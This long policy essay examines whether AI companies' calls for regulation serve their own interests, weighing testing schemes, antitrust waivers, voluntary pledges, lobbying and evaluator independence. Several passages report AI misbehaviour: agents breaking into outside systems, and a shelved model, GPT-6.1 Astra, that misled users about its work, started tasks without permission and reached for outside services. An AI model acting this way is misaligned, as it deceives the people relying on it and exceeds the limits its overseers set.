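**Testing and approval.** Amodei compares his scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Sacks calls it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. In August 2026 he predicted that models would line up for tests, that China would win and that the scheme would become "pure regulatory capture" (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

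A queue for testing could help incumbents, because a company with a popular model already on sale keeps earning while it waits and a new competitor doesn't. Amodei says the government could reduce delays by licensing several private testing organisations instead of running one office. On competition, he wrote in November that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". That protects small start-ups but not a well-funded newcomer, which would reach the threshold for those rules before it had much revenue.

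In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). The charge was weak then, because Anthropic was mainly backing disclosure laws. It became more plausible when Anthropic later asked for a regulator that could keep products off the market.

Il Foglio sees embedded evaluators as a textbook case of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic has already accepted the expense, so a law imposing it on other companies would cost Anthropic almost nothing extra. How much it would cost the others depends on the standard. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. A company with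 revenue of $600 million would have to spend a third of it to buy the same service, though a smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators. A fair law would scale the requirement to the size of the developer.

The **speed limit** is the principle most likely to hurt a leading company. The wait would apply only to a model that is "significantly more capable", so whether the rule favours Anthropic depends first on how a bill defines that phrase. If the law compared each model with the best one in the industry, only the company in front would have to wait, and its rivals could catch up. Townhall puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of that lead. But if the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company would wait in turn and the leader would stay in front.

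**Open-weight models.** In June Amodei asked for strong security standards to protect model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, and for a power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights on purpose, and nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Unless a law made an exception, security rules written for closed models could amount to a ban on publishing powerful open ones, which would benefit Anthropic because it sells closed models.

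There is also a real safety argument for treating open models differently, since anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Anthropic therefore has both commercial and moral reasons to support such a rule, so its support is little evidence of its motives. Better evidence would be whether it would accept a law that let a developer publish any model that had passed suitable tests, including tests with the safeguards removed.

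The newsletter AI Central makes a related complaint about the White House Accord of September. The six companies that signed it already have the four layers of control it describes. If Congress turned these into law, AI Central argues, the signers would have written rules they already meet, while open-weight developers and mid-sized rivals would have to build the controls from scratch. However, Nvidia also signed, and it sells chips to open-weight developers, so it would be unlikely to support a plan to put them out of business.

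Townhall points out that Amodei didn't mention product liability in his September essay. An audit costs roughly the same whatever happens afterwards, but damages from a lawsuit grow with the harm a product does, so a big company has more to fear from lawsuits than from audits. Antoni and St. Onge go further and claim that the companies want a liability shield.

In November, in passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that regulation shouldn't weaken existing tort law, which lets injured people sue, and that complying with regulation shouldn't protect a company from liability. But he asked for the milder kind of liability, in which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, rather than strict liability, in which it pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts often accept compliance with regulations as some evidence of care, so a company with clean audits would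 still be in a better position than one without them.

### Rules that are too weak

Sacks worries about regulation that crushes small companies, but a company can also profit from weak regulation if it replaces something stricter. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025), Brennan, Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned of a federal law that would require some basic disclosure and stop states from demanding more. They cited facial recognition as a precedent. When activists wanted to ban its use by police, Washington state instead passed a Microsoft-backed law under which audits were optional.

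The draft bill that leaked in October fits this pattern better than it fits Sacks's. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government intervene over only three kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. AI-powered fraud would not have counted, and the Commerce Department would have been the only agency able to suspend a model.

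Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi goes through point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said any override of state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and liability to the states. He promised clearer wording on the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that a laboratory can shut down its models. He said the government's blocking power needed a meaningful legal standard to prevent abuse, but not one so high that the government could never use that power.

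He also said that the bar of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties came directly from California law. The figures do, but California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on, while the draft made them a condition for stopping a model. The draft's use of them is much more convenient for a company. Thezvi observes that even the July attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have reached the bar. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

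In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that the industry would get weak rules or none at all, and they were less concerned about strict rules that protect incumbents. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured US policy. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as a way companies get what they want.

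Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. The interviews took place more than two years before Anthropic asked for a power to block models. They are evidence of what informed outsiders feared, but they can't show whether a 2027 law would favour the companies.

### Permission to cooperate

Amodei's plan for a slowdown includes cooperation between competitors, which US antitrust law restricts. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation. Existing protections for joint research would only partly cover such a slowdown. Amodei therefore wrote in September that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

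Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded within days. He said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that the regulations would be barriers to entry and that the exemption would let the companies behind those barriers stop competing. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he later called the combination "moat-digging".

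Ferguson disliked regulation long before Amodei asked for it. He cited Stigler's article in a speech in Seoul published by the FTC (2025), and in April 2026 he told senators that broad early regulation of AI was "a recipe for killing innovation" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026), so his alarm is weak evidence about this particular request. His argument still deserves an answer, especially because a barrier to entry does more damage in a market that newcomers could otherwise afford to join. He had said in August that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called competition between developers "pretty ferocious".

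OpenAI replied that it didn't need the antitrust exemption. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law allowed enough cooperation and offered to meet any laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

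These statements don't quite answer Amodei, because cooperation on safety can mean either that companies warn each other about a vulnerability or that they agree on how fast to develop their products. Mondaq notes that guidance from 2014 already allows competitors to share technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or the timing of releases, all of which a slowdown would involve.

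Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a modest antitrust exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But on 7 October Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

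Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere has its own interest in saying so because it is a smaller rival. But he is right about the risk, because companies that are legally allowed to discuss how fast to build are also well placed to discuss prices and customers.

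Amodei's November proposal would remove much of the problem. If a government agency set the pace, each company would obey the agency and would not need an agreement with its competitors. Ferguson would have better reason to suspect a company that preferred private talks under an exemption when a public rule was available.

### What a privacy law did to competition

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, is a useful test of whether regulation helps big technology companies, because researchers could compare the market before and after it took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 websites with tools for advertising, measuring traffic and similar tasks. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from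 the EU.

Small suppliers lost the most. A standard index of market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook increased their relative shares. Websites seem to have dropped less familiar suppliers and kept the largest ones. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded as websites started adding suppliers again, but it persisted in advertising, the field that regulators watched most closely.

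The GDPR helped Google even though it wasn't Google's idea, so a rule can favour incumbents even when none of them designed it. The comparison with AI is limited because the GDPR applies to companies of nearly every size, whereas a law with a $500 million threshold would exempt the kind of small supplier that lost business in 2018. The websites were also free to choose a well-known supplier because it seemed safe, and business customers might do the same with AI if only the largest developers received government approval.

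Anthropic's shares rose 5% on 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno in *Страх от загуба на контрол*. This is a hint that investors expected the company to gain from the rules, or at least that the proposal didn't frighten them. But the shares had been volatile since the listing, and investors may have doubted that Congress would pass anything.

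### Two market leaders that backed regulation

In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, supported the law, as did the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The next-largest companies, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

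The nickname was partly justified, because limits on advertising make it harder for smokers to hear about a new brand, which helps the brand they already know. New products also needed the agency's permission, while those on sale before a cut-off date in 2007 could stay. The interests of the health campaigners and the company differed on details such as menthol. The law banned cigarettes with fruit and candy flavours but left menthol, which made up about a quarter of the market, for the agency to deal with later.

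The benefit to the public is harder to establish. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, but it had been falling for decades, and taxes and e-cigarettes also contributed. The law did ban misleading labels such as "light", and it gave the government a regulator it had lacked. Health campaigners who accepted Philip Morris's help got much of what they wanted, on terms the company could tolerate.

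DuPont's support for regulation more clearly benefited the public. In the 1970s, chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, then the world's largest maker of CFCs, resisted regulation for more than a decade, although it had promised to stop production if the evidence became convincing. In 1986 it backed international limits, which governments agreed on the next year in the Montreal Protocol. In 1988, after new measurements of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

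DuPont had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs. They brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was developing substitutes that would sell for much higher prices once CFCs were off the market. It also needed the limits to be international, because American rules alone would have left foreign producers free to take its customers. Amodei is in a similar position when he asks for a slowdown that binds his competitors.

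The treaty worked anyway. Countries have phased out almost all production of the gases it covers, and the ozone layer over most of the world is expected to return to its 1980 level by around 2040, according to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations. DuPont profited from a rule that protected everyone, which isn't capture by Wei and colleagues' definition.

Two features of the treaty kept DuPont's interest in check. Scientists outside the company measured the ozone, and governments regularly reviewed the limits and tightened them when the evidence changed. Even so, some of the substitutes that DuPont and its competitors sold were HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the treaty to limit HFCs too.

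## What the signers have given up and which promises they have kept

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules that would slow the whole industry. Each can also slow itself down without a law, and both did so several times in the second half of 2026. Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than signatures, but outsiders need to know what the company actually gave up each time, whether it would have done so anyway, and who else can confirm it.

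A company's motives are harder to judge when it halts work after a security failure. It may care deeply about safety, but it would probably have had to halt the work anyway.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July. On 18 August the company announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it meant to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model. The pause presumably slowed its progress, but OpenAI had to find out how its agents had carried out the attack before it trained more of them.

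InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, one of several incidents that preceded the second pause. During that pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman and Brockman's November memo presented the pause as a safety decision that put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

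OpenAI may have given up less by pausing than it seems. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Astra's popularity had left OpenAI short of computing power, and that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that aren't training a model can often serve customers instead, so a company with a shortage loses less by pausing. Nothing shows that the shortage caused the pause. Outside investigators examined the July attack, but the public relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of what it stopped and for how long.

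The company's third act, which is easier to see from outside, was to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but called it off in late September. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at long tasks, but it more often misled users about what it had done, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. It also started tasks without permission and tried to use outside services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said the model didn't fully meet the company's standards. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that honesty was among the tests it failed.

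Shelving a nearly finished product is a bigger sacrifice than pausing for two weeks. However, businesses pay for agents that follow instructions and report truthfully on their work, so a software company unconcerned about human extinction might also have held this model back. OpenAI kept much of its investment, since it plans to use the model's base for further training. It also had a cheaper model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched almost immediately at its developer conference. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost* describes the launch as an escalation of OpenAI's price war with Anthropic.

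### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first slowdown also followed a failure. During cybersecurity tests, its models broke into the systems of three outside organisations because a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. On 31 August the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. One would expect any competent company to do this after such an incident, and the same is true of OpenAI's August pause.

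The delay Amodei announced on 30 November looks more like a free choice. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision and the delay would get longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

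He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of work means losing about as much progress as the company made in twelve weeks the year before, which supports his view.

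Anthropic is still doing small-scale research and has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is a few per cent of its staff, though presumably a larger share of its engineers. Some of the work also protects Anthropic's own property. Tighter security around the model's weights makes an expensive product harder to steal, so a company with no interest in safety might have paid for that too.

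The computing bill is a poor measure of the sacrifice. Under its contracts with SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It owes the money whether or not it is pretraining a new model, and it can use the chips to serve customers. A run that starts in January will also have more chips available than one that started in November, though the timing could be a coincidence.

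Outsiders have better confirmation of Anthropic's delay than of OpenAI's pauses. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It warned that such delays could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic later presented the delay as safety leadership, and that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one. Its author still believes that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

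The prospectus is the more credible of the two announcements, because a company selling shares has little to gain from telling buyers that it has just fallen behind schedule. Such a company does have a legal reason to disclose every risk it can think of, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages, but that gives it no reason to invent a delay.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller step. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as his own company will. Anthropic may still use the model immediately for security and safety research, and it decides which work qualifies. Any careful developer would spend some of those two weeks testing the new model anyway. Tech Trenches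 compares the wait to a rules file that coding agents sometimes ignore.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's main example of an earlier sacrifice is Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a good part of a several-month lead as a result. If so, this was a bigger sacrifice than the six weeks, but the size of the lead is his own estimate.

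VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has also pushed back its release schedule for frontier models, and that many employees at both companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. A company that agreed would have strong commercial reasons to wait, because a disaster could cost it far more than a late launch.

Anthropic's best-documented loss followed its refusal, in February 2026, to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon broke off a contract worth up to $200 million and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. The Pentagon announced the punishment itself, so the evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. The refusal shows that the company will sometimes accept a financial loss to keep a rule it has set for itself,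 though it may also have pleased employees and customers. But the dispute had little to do with the pace of AI, and it is not direct evidence of whether Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model.

### Business during the slowdown

The companies went on launching products and raising money throughout these months.

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Business |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training; Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | – |
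| 3 September | – | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | – | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol |
| October | Anthropic discloses a delay to pretraining | Anthropic publishes its prospectus; OpenAI looks for new investors |
| 9 November | – | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
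| 19 November | – | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait | Its shares close 15.9% higher |

These launches don't prove that the pauses were fake, because the models on sale in November had finished training earlier. A delay to pretraining will mostly affect what Anthropic can sell in 2027, so the companies had yet to bear most of the cost when they took credit for pausing. Anthropic could also easily afford to wait. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to thezvi, who thinks the company plays down in its prospectus how willing it is to bear real costs for safety.

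Anthropic's shares were up about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay and had gained $14.57 by the close, which made each founder's stake worth about $3.5 billion more. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors liked the essay, but if they thought the six-week delay was a serious loss, the effect on the share price was too small to see.

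### Lobbying and political money

Lobbying is another test, because a company can ask for regulation in general and still fight each specific bill. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and that such rules belonged in federal law. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

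Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers accepted several of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a letter in favour. Signers still at those two companies publicly contradicted their employers, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction than those on the July 2026 letter. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

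SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, required much less of developers. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before it became law. The endorsement was useful to the bill's backers, but Anthropic gave up little by making it. OpenAI had urged Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to the EU's code of practice or to a federal testing agreement.

A company that wants outside auditors could also have campaigned for two other California bills, neither of which set off a public fight like the one over SB 1047. SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct. A company might support SB 813 purely to limit its liability. AB 1405 offers no such protection, so supporting it would be better evidence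 that a company wants honest audits.

In June 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposal by Republicans in Congress to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. He called it "too blunt" and asked for a national transparency standard instead, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports. The ban would have spared Anthropic dozens of state laws, so he was speaking against a simple business interest. He also argued that the law might have to make companies disclose their safety practices, because their incentive to disclose them could change as models grew more powerful. A few months earlier, OpenAI had suggested that companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state rules.

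Political money from the AI industry has gone to opposing sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a fundraising group launched in August 2025, wants light national rules and opposes most state regulation of AI. Federal election filings show that Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and the gift is public because Anthropic announced it. Meta set up its own groups for state elections.

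Brockman's donations seem inconsistent with the memo he signed in November 2026, which called for shared limits on AI. He could reply that he wants one national standard instead of fifty state ones, or that the summer's attacks changed his mind. But he spent far more opposing state rules in 2025 than it cost him to sign the memo. Anthropic's gift matches its public position better, but $20 million is a small sum for a company that raised $30 billion from investors the same month. The money also went to candidates likely to pass laws Anthropic had asked for.

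### The White House commitments

The most thorough check on the companies' promises covers those they made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signers, including Apple, which joined a year after the rest. They split the eight commitments into 30 requirements based on the original wording. A company scored 1 for each requirement that its own published documents showed it had met, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and requirement. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

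The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 requirements, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

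Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible with that many zeros. The next lowest score, 34.4%, was for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

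Every company met the requirement to report what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. This would also be consistent with self-interest, because a list of a product's abilities advertises it. The highest average score, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-made audio and images, but many companies got those points automatically because they made no models that generate either.

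The scores measure what companies published, but only one of their commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how, since a detailed account could help thieves. Another might earn points for a policy that it ignores. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They credited Meta with protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse.

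The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company might have done the same without signing. The data end in 2024, before the events that led to the 2026 pledges. The safer conclusion is that two years after the first companies signed, outsiders still couldn't tell whether most of them had kept some of their promises. OpenAI's score of 83% doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises.

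### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By late 2025, METR had counted 12 published frameworks, and the number of signers had grown to 20. xAI published only a draft in time for Paris and then missed its own deadline for the final version.

The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they apply them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, weeks before it published a full safety report. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

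The central promise was to hold back models that are too dangerous. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. It released the model with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. The release is consistent with the Seoul text if the safeguards work, but OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what the governments at Seoul intended.

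### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had made its own version of the promise to hold back. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, it would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and the danger was serious. It also promised regular risk reports and a public plan for improving its safety work.

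Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone while rivals were racing ahead. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage governments to pass similar rules, but by 2026 the US federal government had passed none.

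Holden Karnofsky made an earlier argument for letting companies revise such promises in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compared the promises to an early version of a product, which a company releases with known gaps and improves as it learns. He argued that research good enough to justify firm rules might take decades, so critics should worry less about rough drafts and look at how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions. Karnofsky has a conflict of interest himself, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company soon after he published the article.

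His comparison works well when a company discovers that a test is useless or a threshold is in the wrong place. It works less well for the pledge to pause, because Anthropic had learned that pausing would be expensive, but little about AI risk that made it a worse idea. Competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and presumably accepted some credit for it. Critics had predicted for years that the companies would drop such promises once they became inconvenient, since nobody outside could enforce them.

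In Anthropic's defence, it changed the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it. Since October 2024, its policy had also contained an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. People who read the whole document had some warning. The argument about careless rivals may be correct, but it serves Anthropic's interests and would equally excuse every other company in the race.

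Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for others to do the same. Because no pledge required the delay, it is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted in November 2026. But it is poor evidence of what they will do when a delay would last more than six weeks, and the pledge that would have indicated this is no longer in force.

### When breaking a promise is illegal

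A company can sometimes get into legal trouble for breaking a voluntary promise. Under the long-standing policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, a company deceives consumers if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. No law required Snapchat to tell users that their messages would disappear, but in 2014 it had to settle with the FTC because recipients could easily save them.

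An AI company could get into the same trouble if it advertised that it tests every model for certain dangers and then skipped the tests. The FTC would have to show that the claim was specific enough to be false and that it mattered to customers. A promise to be "responsible" is probably too vague. A threshold for biological weapons might be precise enough, but few people choose a chatbot because of it. If a company publicly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, the law on deception does little to hold the company to it afterward.

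A first case often ends with an order governing the company's conduct, and large fines usually come only if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

California's SB 53 provides a more direct route by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The penalty for breaking this rule is up to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in less than seven minutes at its October rate of revenue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its scaling policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company can submit one text to satisfy the law and keep another that reflects what it does.

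The FTC opened an investigation of the AI industry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents with their agents. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for records of security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, where a deceptive claim about safety would be likely to appear.

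On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the spokesperson didn't say which companies. In a prospectus filed the same day, Anthropic warned investors that the government would probably continue to single it out. By 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The FTC has not said that the pledges themselves are its target.

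The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters that companies must answer for harm their chatbots do. He also said the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That account is less frightening than the companies' warnings, but it could cost the companies more because it blames the people who gave the instructions.

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and want civil penalties and court orders to stop the alleged deception, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The claims are mostly about harm to children and vulnerable users. But Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how adequate its safety testing was while weakening safeguards to make money.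 OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. If the states win on the testing claims, other companies will have to be more careful about what they say they test.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the dangers, document their tests and report serious incidents, and European officials can enforce it without showing that anybody was deceived. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or possibly January over the summer's break-ins. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at its October revenue rate. The Act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale,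 so the companies may argue that it doesn't cover models that escaped during testing.

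## Whether the outside evaluators are independent

The public relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of what it paused in 2026 and for how long. An outside evaluator working inside the company could confirm or correct that account. But companies can pick evaluators who will go easy on them, so evaluators need checking for conflicts of interest too. Six questions cover most of the ways a company can influence an evaluator:

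- Who chooses the evaluator? A company that chooses can look for a lenient one.
- Who pays? An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep it happy.
- Who sets the scope? Honest answers to harmless questions can make a dangerous company look safe.
- Who decides what to publish? A finding that stays secret warns nobody.
- Who can dismiss the evaluator? The threat can soften a report even if nobody says it aloud.
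- What personal or donor ties exist? Evaluators may hope for a job at the company or take money from its investors.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

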